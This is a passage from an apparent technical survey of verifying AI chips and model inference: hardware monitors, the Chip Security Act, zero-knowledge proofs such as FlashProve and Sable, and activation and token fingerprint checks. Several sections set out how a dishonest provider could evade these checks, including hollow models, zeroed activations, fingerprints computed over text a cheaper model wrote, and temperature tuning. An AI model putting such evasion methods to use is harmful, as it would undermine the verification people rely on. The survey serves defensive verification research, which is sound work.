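*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also considers devices outside the accelerators. Network taps would record a random sample of the data moving between servers or chips, and analog sensors would record power, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Secured computers would compare these records with the operator's declarations, partly by repeating some of the declared work. Such devices can reveal a violation but can't stop it. Precise monitoring might need one device for every accelerator, which would mean making and installing millions. One per rack would cost less but be less precise.

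| | On the accelerator | flexHEG | Separate devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observes | Code, data and results directly | Data entering and leaving, possibly memory | Samples of traffic, power, temperature |
| Can enforce | Licences, refusal to run | Blocked workloads, disabling after tampering | Nothing without other mechanisms |
| Retrofit | Only what firmware can add | Partly, for example with a new network card | Mostly, but the best taps need redesigned parts |
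| Cost | New chips where firmware is not enough | $10–100 million to develop | Up to one device per accelerator |
| Delay | 3.7–7.9 years for new silicon | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Depends on unsolved analysis problems |

### On-chip or separate hardware

Mechanisms on the chip can observe a workload most directly. Verifiers who rely on sensors outside the chip have to infer what the accelerator is doing, so an operator could hide a small share of its computation within the margin of error. Encryption makes this inference harder. Blackwell GPUs, for example, can encrypt their NVLink traffic, so a tap on those links would record only ciphertext unless the operator shared the key.

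The case for separate hardware is that accelerator makers have priorities other than security. Security features can slow a chip down or delay its release, and the verifier may not trust the company that designed the chip or the factory that made it. A flaw in the silicon usually can't be patched, so fixing it may mean replacing the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion, or $30,000 each. A separate device can be simple and built for security, and both sides can inspect it. However, one expert interviewed for the paper said that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had obtained.

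In the long term, Petrie and Aarne prefer an option between the two. They think a guarantee processor would be safest on the accelerator's own die, where signals are harder to alter, but they would keep it as a distinct block with an open design. For an agreement between rival states, separate devices seem the better starting point because neither side has to trust the other's chips.

Others would use existing TEEs in the meantime. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that TEEs and related methods already provide, or nearly provide, several functions that governance needs, and that current hardware can protect weights without purpose-built chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), however, classes TEEs on accelerators as still needing research before governments can rely on them. The disagreement is partly about whom the hardware must resist, since existing TEEs can stop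 many remote intruders but not an owner with an interposer.

Petrie and Aarne expected TEE-backed software to be good enough for some domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it, but researchers have since shown how little such an attack can cost. TEEs are still worth using because they are available and developers can test automated compliance checks on them, but high-stakes uses also need inspections or tamper-evident seals. Even an unbroken TEE proves only what ran inside it, and an operator can run something else outside.

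### Failure, control and sabotage

If every accelerator relied on the same guarantee processor, one design flaw could undermine them all. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the same checks on three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result. They acknowledge that more processors might also give saboteurs more points of entry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends combining hardware with largely independent sources of evidence, including whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

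Customers may also fear that a vendor or government could use the hardware to spy on them or switch off their chips. The fear is reasonable, since O'Gara and colleagues mention deactivating chips found in export-controlled countries as one possible use of location reports. They argue that reliable reports could also make wider export bans less necessary, letting more countries keep buying chips. In flexHEG, any change to the rules would need signatures from a set number of parties (k out of n). The design could also guarantee every owner a reduced level of performance that later updates can't take away. But if that guaranteed version had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation.

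A false alarm or a forged command could do serious damage if it permanently disabled thousands of accelerators. Keeping monitoring devices offline would make it harder for an attacker to send a command to all of them at once. Licensing could also work without giving the verifier a veto. The operator's own chips could approve licences while the verifier monitors the chips' communications and so learns of every licence. If the verifier only needs to know what the chips have done, tamper-evident hardware may be enough. Permanent disablement makes sense mainly when an operator has to make a binding promise about future use, and even then the parties would have to decide whether it is worth the risk.

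### The US Chip Security Act

The US proposal that has advanced furthest, the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), deals with chip smuggling. It was introduced in the House as H.R. 3447 on 15 May 2025. The introduced version required advanced chips to have location verification before export, according to The Lobby's *H.R. 3447*. A House committee voted 42 to 0 to approve a replacement text on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

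The committee's text allows more kinds of mechanism and leaves the choice to the Commerce Department. It defines a "chip security mechanism" as software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and it counts periodic on-site audits as one. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate (CBO, 2026) lists audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. If the department chose audits, exporters could comply without changing the chip. The mechanism would only have to show whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip, so the bill would not require the workload checks that flexHEG offers. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to this delay and points out that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, which would give smugglers time to prepare.

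The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says NVIDIA representatives privately told him the company could implement the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require "neocloud" customers (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits.

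Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by 4 December 2026 the bill had cleared the last approval it needed to be included in the annual defence act. It was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for the last half century.

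## Zero-knowledge proofs of model inference

A verifier who relies on attestation or a sealed enclosure has to trust that nobody has broken into the chip, and usually that its maker has kept the signing keys safe. A cryptographic proof of inference needs neither assumption. The provider publishes a short value, called a commitment, that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The provider then attaches a proof to each reply. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that anyone can check the proof at any later time without having the weights.

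The provider proves that it knows weights W that match the commitment and satisfy

$$y = F(W, x, s),$$

where x is the prompt, y is the reply, s is the seed for any random choices and F is a public description of the model's arithmetic. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns that this is true but nothing else about W. Researchers call the field zero-knowledge machine learning.

A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets the user check that the output came from the right model, but it doesn't hide the user's input from the provider. For example, a provider that summarises a medical letter still sees the letter. The proof also doesn't show which machine did the work or what else that machine was doing.

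### Freivalds' check

Most of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, and it is much easier to check a matrix product than to compute one. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a simple way to do this in the 1970s. Suppose a provider claims that AB = C, with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&12\end{pmatrix}.$$

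The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (1, 2), and compares A(Br) with Cr. Since Br = (2, 7), A(Br) and Cr both equal (16, 34). If the provider had changed the last entry of C to 13, Cr would be (16, 36) and the verifier would catch the error.

The verifier must choose r after the provider has fixed C. The false matrix would have passed with r = (1, 0), because this vector multiplies the second column by zero. If the entries of r are chosen at random from p values and the arithmetic is modular, as described below, a false C passes with probability at most 1/p. For two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, the check takes about 2,700 times fewer multiplications than computing the product the standard way.

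Freivalds' check alone isn't enough for a hosted model, because the verifier needs all three matrices and one of them usually contains the secret weights. Proof systems also use random tests, but let the provider do nearly all the computation.

### Committing to the weights

An ordinary hash of the weights file would stop the provider from changing the weights later, but the provider would have to reveal the whole file to prove anything about its contents. Systems such as Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve therefore encode the weights with an error-correcting code first. The code adds redundant values, so changing a single weight alters a large share of the encoded data. The provider puts the encoded data in a Merkle tree, the tree of hashes described earlier, and publishes the root.

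The provider can later prove the value of a weighted sum of the weights. As part of this proof, the verifier requests the encoded data at random positions and checks the hashes linking that data to the root. Because the encoding is redundant, a false value would conflict with the data at many positions, so checking a modest number of random positions will almost certainly expose it.

### Arithmetic in a finite field

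The proofs use arithmetic in a finite field, which here consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime. Any larger result is replaced by its remainder after division by p. The field allows exact division, and two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, which makes random tests reliable.

Wrapping around can also help a cheat. With p = 7, the product 3 × 4 has the remainder 5, so a provider could claim that 3 × 4 = 5 and pass a check in the field. zkLLM, a system from 2024, avoids this by using primes so large that no value in the model reaches them. Sable uses a much smaller one,

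$$p = 2^{31} - 2^{24} + 1 = 2{,}130{,}706{,}433,$$

because GPUs handle 31-bit numbers quickly. This leaves little room to spare. A sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹, and one of the sums in the attention layers can reach 2³⁰. Solberg therefore had to prove limits on both sides of every equation to ensure that it holds for ordinary integers too.

### The sumcheck protocol

The sumcheck protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, lets a verifier check a long sum by evaluating a single term at a random point. The first step is to write each matrix as a polynomial in its row and column numbers. If i, j and k are each 0 or 1, the matrices above become

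$$A(i,k) = 1 + 2i + k, \quad B(k,j) = 2 - 2j - k + 4jk, \quad C(i,j) = 4 + 6i + 2j.$$

The product rule is then C(i, j) = A(i, 0)B(0, j) + A(i, 1)B(1, j). It also holds for values of i and j other than 0 and 1. The verifier picks such values at random, say i = 2 and j = 3, which gives C(2, 3) = 22. This number is a weighted sum of all four entries of C (2 × 4 − 3 × 6 − 4 × 10 + 6 × 12), so it serves the same purpose as the random combination in Freivalds' check.

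The provider now sends a polynomial in the one remaining variable:

$$g(k) = A(2,k)\,B(k,3) = (5 + k)(11k - 4) = 11k^2 + 51k - 20.$$

The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = −20 + 42 = 22, as claimed. It then picks a random value for k, say 2, and checks that g(2) = 126 equals A(2, 2) × B(2, 3) = 7 × 18.

If the provider had again changed the last entry of C to 13, C(2, 3) would be 28, and the true g would fail the first check. The provider could send a false polynomial that adds up to 28, such as 11k² + 51k − 17, but its value at k = 2 is 129 instead of 126. A false quadratic can match the true one at no more than two values of k, and Sable picks k from about 2¹²⁴ values.

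Larger matrices need more rounds, one for each binary digit of k. A sum of 8,192 terms takes 13 rounds, because 2¹³ = 8,192. In each round the verifier replaces one digit with a random number, which halves the number of terms left.

At the end, the verifier needs only one value from A and one from B. If B holds the weights, the provider supplies B(2, 3) and proves that it matches the commitment. A is the layer's input, which is the previous layer's output, so A(2, 2) becomes the next claim to check. The proof works backwards through the model from the reply to the prompt, which the verifier already knows.

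The provider can put the whole exchange in one file instead of trading messages with the other side in every round. It computes each "random" choice by hashing everything it has written so far, including the commitment.

### Lookup tables for non-linear functions

Some steps of a model, such as rounding or the exponential function in attention, are hard to express as sums and products. For these steps, the designers publish a table of permitted input and output pairs. For example, the table for a function that replaces negative numbers with zero would contain (−1, 0) and (2, 2), but not (−1, 1). The provider must prove that every pair it used is in the table.

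LogUp, the method used in Sable, turns each pair into a single number with the help of a random value. Let f₁, f₂ and so on be the numbers the provider looked up, t a number in the table and mₜ how often the provider used it. The verifier checks that

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\alpha - f_i} = \sum_t \frac{m_t}{\alpha - t}$$

at a random α. A pair that isn't in the table adds a term on the left that nothing on the right can match.

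This fails if the provider repeats a false pair exactly p times, because p equals zero in the field and the terms cancel. Long texts require enough lookups to make this possible. Running a 32-billion-parameter model on 16,384 tokens takes about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups, hundreds of times Sable's p. Solberg splits the lookups into roughly 650 groups, each with fewer than p lookups, and counts each group separately.

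### Hiding the weights

The provider computes each value it reveals in these steps from the weights, so someone who collected enough values could solve for the weights. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. They suit open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

In a zero-knowledge system, the provider adds random values to the weights before encoding them, so the entries it later reveals look random whatever the weights are. It also adds a random polynomial to the one it sums in the sumcheck protocol. It commits to the random polynomial in advance, so the verifier can account for it without seeing the original polynomial.

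The randomness in the commitment runs out as the provider reveals more entries. According to Solberg, a FlashProve commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests. With 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, after which the provider has to commit again.

FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights, a risk that Anthropic did not address in this version.

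Software bugs are another risk. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove the protocol secure and to write a slow reference verifier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the fast C++ verifier agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof. The prover has not been formally checked in this way. A bug in it could expose the model's weights, because the prover generates the random numbers that hide them, but could not make a correct verifier accept a false claim.

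### What the proofs cost

zkLLM proved the output of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof of around 200 KB, according to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026). A system called VerInf later took on the much larger Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, but needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, by Anthropic's account.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve on 2 November 2026, and Solberg published Sable later that month. Both run on a single GPU.

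| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, about 17 billion parameters active per token | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time | 221–226 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 s for one request of 4,096 tokens |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB | 134.8 MiB |
| Verification on one CPU core or thread | 21 s | 19 s |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

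Much of FlashProve's speed comes from the structure of Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token, so the prover can ignore the rest. FlashProve also needs to work on many requests at once to be fast. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 111 tokens per second for a batch of 24 but only 17 for a single request. Preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes.

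Proving an inference still takes far more computation than running the model. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve uses about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving software on eight H100s, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives a range of 71–93 times. These figures compare proving with prefill, in which a model processes existing text all at once. Generating a reply token by token usually takes more GPU time per token, so the overhead relative to a complete request is probably lower. By comparison, a GPU's confidential mode adds an overhead of a few per cent when well configured.

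Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a computation as the computation itself takes, and a proof costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Solberg measured this ratio against Sable's own serving software, so it doesn't show that Sable is more efficient than FlashProve. For each active parameter and token, Solberg finds that FlashProve takes about as long as Sable does on an ordinary model, and one-eleventh to one-sixth as long as Sable does on a mixture of experts.

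At these prices a provider is unlikely to prove every reply, but it could prove a sample. Gong and colleagues describe audits in which the provider answers first and generates a proof later if somebody asks for one. At FlashProve's overhead, proving one request in 1,000 would add about 7–9% to the GPU time for prefill. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of its replies, and the verifier picks requests at random after receiving the replies. The chance that none of the substituted replies is picked in 100,000 requests is

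$$(1 - 0.001 \times 0.05)^{100{,}000} \approx 0.7\%.$$

This works only if an honest provider can always produce the proof, and with today's serving software it often can't.

### The proved model and the served model

Most models run on floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A GPU may change the order when it handles a different number of requests at once. These differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

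FlashProve and Sable avoid the problem by proving inference for an integer version of the model, in which every rounding step has exactly one correct result. Solberg compared Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the original on a standard set of Wikipedia text and found that both ranked the same next token highest at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version of Maverick disagreed with the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

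If the two versions differed independently at 6.8% of positions, they would agree throughout a 100-token reply less than 0.1% of the time. FlashProve's developers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model's first choices, and none matched at every position, according to Ticong in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. A check that required a match at every position would therefore have failed a provider on all 192 replies, even if it had run exactly the advertised model.

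The provider could serve the integer version itself. The loss of quality may be acceptable, since Sable's versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But the provider would have to replace its serving software and lose some of the speed engineers have tuned it for.

FlashProve's checks are looser than Sable's. Its main benchmark proves only one token per request, the integer model's top choice given the preceding text. An optional policy covers every token of a reply but allows tokens that were not the top choice, which gives a dishonest provider some room to steer the answer. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling or detect when a provider cuts a reply short. Sable's proofs cover every token, where the reply stops, and the random choices, whose seed depends on a number supplied by the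 customer.

### FlashProve-Next

In FlashProve-Next, published in November 2026, the independent researcher Song tries to prove what production software computes. The project is separate from Anthropic's. The provider commits to the weights in the number format it actually uses, its hidden system prompt and its rule for choosing tokens. The serving software runs as usual while small additions record the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. A background program later proves that a random sample of these blocks was computed correctly.

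The proof recomputes each sampled block from the inputs the software recorded, and accepts the recorded output if it falls within the rounding error expected for that operation. Errors don't build up from layer to layer, because every block starts from its recorded inputs. Song tested about 3.8 million blocks and rows of honest computation from five models on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, and the check rejected none of them.

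If a share σ of the computation is wrong, the chance that k random samples reveal it is

$$1 - (1 - \sigma)^k.$$

With σ = 0.5, 20 samples would miss the problem about one time in a million. Song uses 105 because the provider generates the samples by hashing and could keep changing its commitment until they miss the problem. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider's chance of success is at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹. FlashProve-Next draws 105 samples from each of three stages (processing the prompt, computing the reply and choosing the tokens), for a total of 315.

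In exchange for this saving, the default settings guarantee detection only when at least half of the work in one of these groups is wrong. A provider could compute 49% of every reply incorrectly and never fail. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much computation for proving. The default is reasonable for the wholesale cheating Song had in mind, because a reply from a cheaper model would make nearly every block wrong. It gives little protection against an attacker who changes one dose in the summary of a medical letter, and Song excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

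Song also describes a larger gap, in which a provider could set the intermediate results for the prompt to zero above an early layer and keep the later layers consistent with those zeros. Song estimates that this might save about 70% of the work of processing the prompt, while only about 4% of that work would count as wrong. Song regards the trick as too exotic to defend against, because the provider would have to do computations whose only purpose is to satisfy FlashProve-Next's checks. Song has not measured the effect on the quality of replies, but a provider with a financial reason to cheat could measure it.

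The prototype is also far from production scale. Its main test on a complete reply used a 0.6-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-0.6B. Proving took 450 seconds of GPU time, even with the smaller set of 153 samples that is enough when an outside party supplies the randomness. Song has run parts of the system on a 30-billion-parameter model, but with public weights. The mathematical argument that the newest version hides the weights is incomplete.

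FlashProve-Next proves, inside the zero-knowledge proof, that the entries that would otherwise be revealed are correct. The public therefore never sees them, and the commitment remains usable after repeated proofs. This technique might be useful in other systems.

### Hollow models

Even a perfect proof would not show what kind of model the provider committed to. It would establish only that some set of weights matches the commitment and produces the reply under the declared architecture. Gong and colleagues show how a provider can exploit this with a "hollow LLM", a large model whose weights are chosen to make it behave exactly like a small one.

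One construction adds layers that do nothing. A typical layer takes its input X, computes an adjustment and adds it:

$$X' = X + \varphi(\tilde{X} W_1)\,W_2.$$

Here X̃ is a rescaled copy of X, φ is a simple non-linear function, and W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. If W₂ contains only zeros, the adjustment is zero and X′ = X. The attention part of the layer has a similar final matrix, which the provider can also set to zero. A provider with a 20-layer model could add 60 such layers, advertise an 80-layer model and skip the extra layers when it answers customers.

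The other construction makes the model wider. The provider places several copies of each small weight matrix along the diagonal of a larger one and fills the rest with zeros. With two copies, the declared matrix has four times as many entries, but both copies do the same calculation, so the provider has to run only one.

The proofs remain valid because the declared model would give the same answers. In a zero-knowledge system, nobody can tell a hollow model from a genuine one by its proofs. The provider must generate proofs for the full declared size, but if auditors ask for them only occasionally, it could easily save more computation on everyday requests than it uses on proofs.

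Gong and colleagues stress that this problem comes from how people have interpreted the proofs, not from a flaw in the cryptography. The proofs establish that the equations hold, but they are not evidence of how much computation the provider did. The researchers call for additional protections that tie a correct answer to a verifiable amount of work. They suggest that behavioural tests, comparisons with a reference model or hardware readings might expose a provider that exaggerates too much, but they did not evaluate these methods.

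The attack matters most when prices or regulations depend on the number of parameters. It matters less to a customer who cares about the quality of the answers, because the provider can't change a hollow model after committing to it. If an outside evaluator tests a model and publishes its commitment with the results, customers can check that they are getting the same model, even if it is hollow.

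Publishing the weights removes the problem, and Gong and colleagues exclude that case from their study. With Sable, anyone can recompute the commitment from a public model file and compare it with the provider's. For a closed model, an auditor could inspect the weights in private and confirm they match the published commitment. Customers would then have to trust the auditor about the model's size, but they could still check each reply themselves.

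## Checking outputs by recomputation and statistical tests

A verifier with a model's weights can check a provider's outputs without a zero-knowledge proof. The verifier picks some of the provider's replies at random, reruns the model on them and compares the results. This takes much less computation than proving each step, and the provider can keep its usual serving software. However, the evidence is only statistical, and the verifier needs its own trusted hardware. Because the verifier also needs the weights, the method mainly suits open models and developers who want to check their own servers.

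Checking a reply also takes less GPU time than writing it, because the verifier can process the whole text at once, while a model writing the reply must read its weights from memory again for each token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (*DiFR*, 2025) put the gain in throughput at three to five times.

### Why honest machines disagree

The simplest check would demand an identical result, but the rounding errors that complicate zero-knowledge proofs also make honest machines disagree slightly. The errors are larger in bf16, a 16-bit format that many models use, because it keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, so 257 rounds to 256:

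$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.$$

The order of the additions depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the GPU is handling. In a mixture-of-experts model, the other requests can also affect which sub-networks process a token.

These differences sometimes change the text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different replies, even though it always chose its top-scoring token. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 1,000 times with the same random seed. When they merged the replies into a tree, about 5% of its points branched, compared with 0.2% on their own server running Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from changing conditions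 in a busy data centre.

The verifier feeds the provider's reply into the model and checks, at each position, which token the model would have chosen after the provider's preceding text. A disagreement at token 50 then doesn't affect the comparison at token 51. If the verifier wrote its own reply instead, one different token could change the rest of the text.

Engineers can remove the variation by fixing the order of every addition. Exact comparison then works if both sides use the same chips and software, but verifiers who check several providers usually have to tolerate small differences.

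### Compact traces of activations

One approach compares activations, the intermediate values that a model computes. The provider saves some of them as an inference fingerprint, and the verifier recomputes them and compares the two sets. Saving all of the final layer's activations for Llama 3.1 8B would take 262 KB for every 32 tokens. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 258 bytes.

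Once every 32 tokens, TOPLOC records only the 128 largest activations in the final layer, because rounding errors mostly affect small values. It stores their positions and values together as a polynomial. For example, if the activation at position 2 is 5 and the one at position 4 is 9, the line y = 2x + 1 passes through both points, and the provider sends only the coefficients 2 and 1. For 128 points, it sends 128 two-byte coefficients, plus two bytes that specify the modular arithmetic. The verifier finds its own 128 largest activations and checks whether the polynomial gives similar values at their positions.

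The main test counts how many of the 128 values have a different exponent (roughly, the order of magnitude). Ong and colleagues allow up to 38 mismatches. Honest runs on different GPUs and with different software produced at most 28. Secretly adding a system prompt produced at least 67, even when the prompt only told the model to praise tacos. Substituting another model, such as Llama 8B for Llama 70B, produced at least 125. A further test on the finer digits caught every provider that ran the model in 16-bit arithmetic when the verifier expected 32-bit.

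The method made no errors in these experiments, but the team chose the limits after analysing some of the same results, so the method may well make a few errors under new conditions. The margin was already small when the provider used an 8-bit format instead of bf16. Creating the fingerprints added only 0.26 milliseconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a practical trial of TOPLOC, in which a reasoning model was trained partly on text that strangers' computers generated. Validators checked random batches up to 100 times faster than contributors had produced them. The project paid for valid batches and penalised invalid ones, and contributors didn't know which batches would be checked, so they had a reason to do all of them honestly.

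In Activation-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues instead compress activations with a random matrix P that both sides share. Each side multiplies its long list of activations a by P to get a short list f = Pa, and the verifier measures the distance between the two short lists. They report results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen batch from an altered server looks more suspicious than one from an honest server, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the provider had compressed the weights to 4 bits, two tokens were enough for an AUC above 0.999.

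Subtler changes take more data to detect. Serving software keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache, and providers can save memory by storing them as 8-bit numbers. When the provider and verifier used different GPUs, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token to detect this change in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with an AUC of 0.999, and TOPLOC needed 32. On matching GPUs, both needed less than one byte per token.

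These verifiers still need a GPU to run the model. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by having the provider commit cryptographically to its activations. The verifier then chooses layers that matter most to the output, and the provider reveals values from them, each with a short proof that it belongs to the committed data. For LLaMA 2, this added 0.97% to the provider's inference time, and checking took 0.12% of inference time. They report up to 48% more robustness to tailored attacks than the best earlier method that needs a GPU.

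Baser and colleagues say that their commitment checks "do not establish provenance", meaning that the commitment doesn't prove the activations came from the right model. The assurance that the reply is correct remains statistical and depends on which values the verifier requests. Someone trustworthy also has to create the system's public parameters and protect the secret behind them.

### Fingerprints for text the model did not write

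A provider can compute activation fingerprints after a different model has written the text. For example, it could have a small model summarize a medical letter, run the advertised model once over the finished text, and save the activations from that pass. These would match the verifier's activations, because the verifier also runs the advertised model over the finished text. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that such fingerprints show only that the text and activations are consistent, not that the advertised model chose the words.

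Their first reply is that a provider who wants valid fingerprints must still run the full model, and so incurs the costs it was trying to avoid. This is only partly convincing, because running the full model once over finished text costs less than generating the text with it. Suppose that pass costs a quarter as much as normal generation, and generating the text with the small model costs a tenth. The cheating provider then spends 35% of what honest generation would cost. The cost also wouldn't deter a provider who wants to change what the output says and doesn't mind the expense.

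The stronger reply is to check how the provider chose the tokens as well. INTELLECT-2's validators, for instance, ran separate checks on sampling.

### Tokens under a shared seed

A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and software then picks one token partly at random. Anyone who knows the seed for the software's random numbers can reproduce the random part of the choice. vLLM picks a token by adding a random number g to each logit ℓ and taking the token with the highest total. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much the random numbers affect the choice.

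Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR repeats this choice with the same seed. If the verifier would have picked token v and the provider reports token c, the score is

$$\delta = \big(\ell_v + T g_v\big) - \big(\ell_c + T g_c\big).$$

Suppose the candidates for the next word of the summary are "daily", "twice" and "never", with totals of 5.3, 5.2 and 1.5. The verifier picks "daily". If the provider wrote "twice", δ is 0.1, which rounding could easily explain. If it wrote "never", δ is 3.8, which is much more suspicious. Honest servers occasionally produce a large δ too, so the verifier caps each value and averages over many tokens.

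The provider doesn't have to save or send anything extra, but it must disclose its sampling method and let the verifier know the seed. Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on about a million tokens per configuration. The table shows how often the provider's token matched the verifier's choice exactly.

| Provider's configuration | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, other GPU type (A100) | 99% | 97% |
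| Honest, other serving software | 99% | 95% |
| 8-bit weights | 97% | 97% |
| 8-bit KV cache | 97% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 85% |

For Llama, every honest configuration matched more often than the altered ones in the table. But for Qwen, an honest server running different software matched less often than a server with 8-bit weights. The team therefore left that software out of its main honest baseline for Qwen, reasoning that its behaviour differed about as much as an 8-bit KV cache would. Verifiers also have to decide in advance which differences they will accept.

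With that baseline, Token-DiFR detected Qwen's 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. Detecting the 8-bit KV cache while keeping false alarms below 1% took up to 10,000 tokens. Even with 10,000 tokens, the average score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. It also missed a simulated bug that picked randomly between the top two candidates for 1% of tokens. A version that counted only the most extreme scores caught the bug with 10,000 tokens.

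A verifier without the seed can still measure how improbable the reply's tokens are, on average, under the model. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a cheat can defeat this test by lowering the temperature of a compressed model until the average matches what the verifier expects. This reduced detection almost to chance, but Token-DiFR still worked.

### How much 1,000 tokens can show

Suppose, as purely illustrative figures, that an honest server disagrees with the verifier on 2% of tokens and an altered one on 5%. If disagreements are independent, the expected numbers in 1,000 tokens, with their standard deviations, are

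$$20 \pm \sqrt{1000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 20 \pm 4.4, \qquad 50 \pm \sqrt{1000 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 50 \pm 6.9.$$

A verifier that flags a server at 34 disagreements would wrongly flag an honest one about 0.2% of the time and miss an altered one about 0.6% of the time.

The test becomes much weaker if the provider alters only one request in ten. A sample of 1,000 tokens drawn from many requests would then contain 23 disagreements on average, which is within the normal range for an honest server, so the alarm would go off only about 2% of the time. To distinguish this 2.3% disagreement rate from an honest server's 2% as reliably as before, the verifier would need about 66,000 tokens.

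The verifier can do better by judging each reply separately. If replies are 1,000 tokens long, checking 44 random ones gives a 99% chance that at least one altered reply fails the test. But 44 tests also create 44 chances for a false alarm, so an honest provider would fail roughly one time in ten. The verifier should therefore use a stricter limit or investigate before accusing the provider. Short replies are harder to judge this way because each contains too little evidence. Activation fingerprints help here because they need only a few tokens.

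### One honest replica

A client without a GPU can send the same task to two or more providers and compare their answers. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method called refereed delegation, which gives the client the right answer as long as at least one provider is honest.

If the answers differ, each provider sends the referee, who may be the client, a list of hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in the model. The referee finds the first operation where the lists differ. If the providers disagree about which operation comes at that point, the referee checks the published design of the model. If they disagree about its inputs, the referee checks the earlier hashes. Otherwise they disagree about its result, and the referee recomputes that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

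Honest providers must produce identical numbers for this to work. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that performs the additions in the same order on every GPU. On A100 GPUs, it made inference 58% slower for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 98% slower for one with 8 billion. Two providers together would use about 3.2 to 4 times the computation of one ordinary run. The baseline used 32-bit arithmetic, the only format RepOps supported, so the slowdown relative to a typical 16-bit service would be greater. RepOps also worked only for models that fit on one GPU.

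The guarantee disappears if all the providers collude. They could also make the same mistake if, for example, they all rent machines from one data centre. Refereed delegation therefore suits open models with many independent hosts, and it can't help the customer of a closed model that only one company serves.

### Tests without the provider's help

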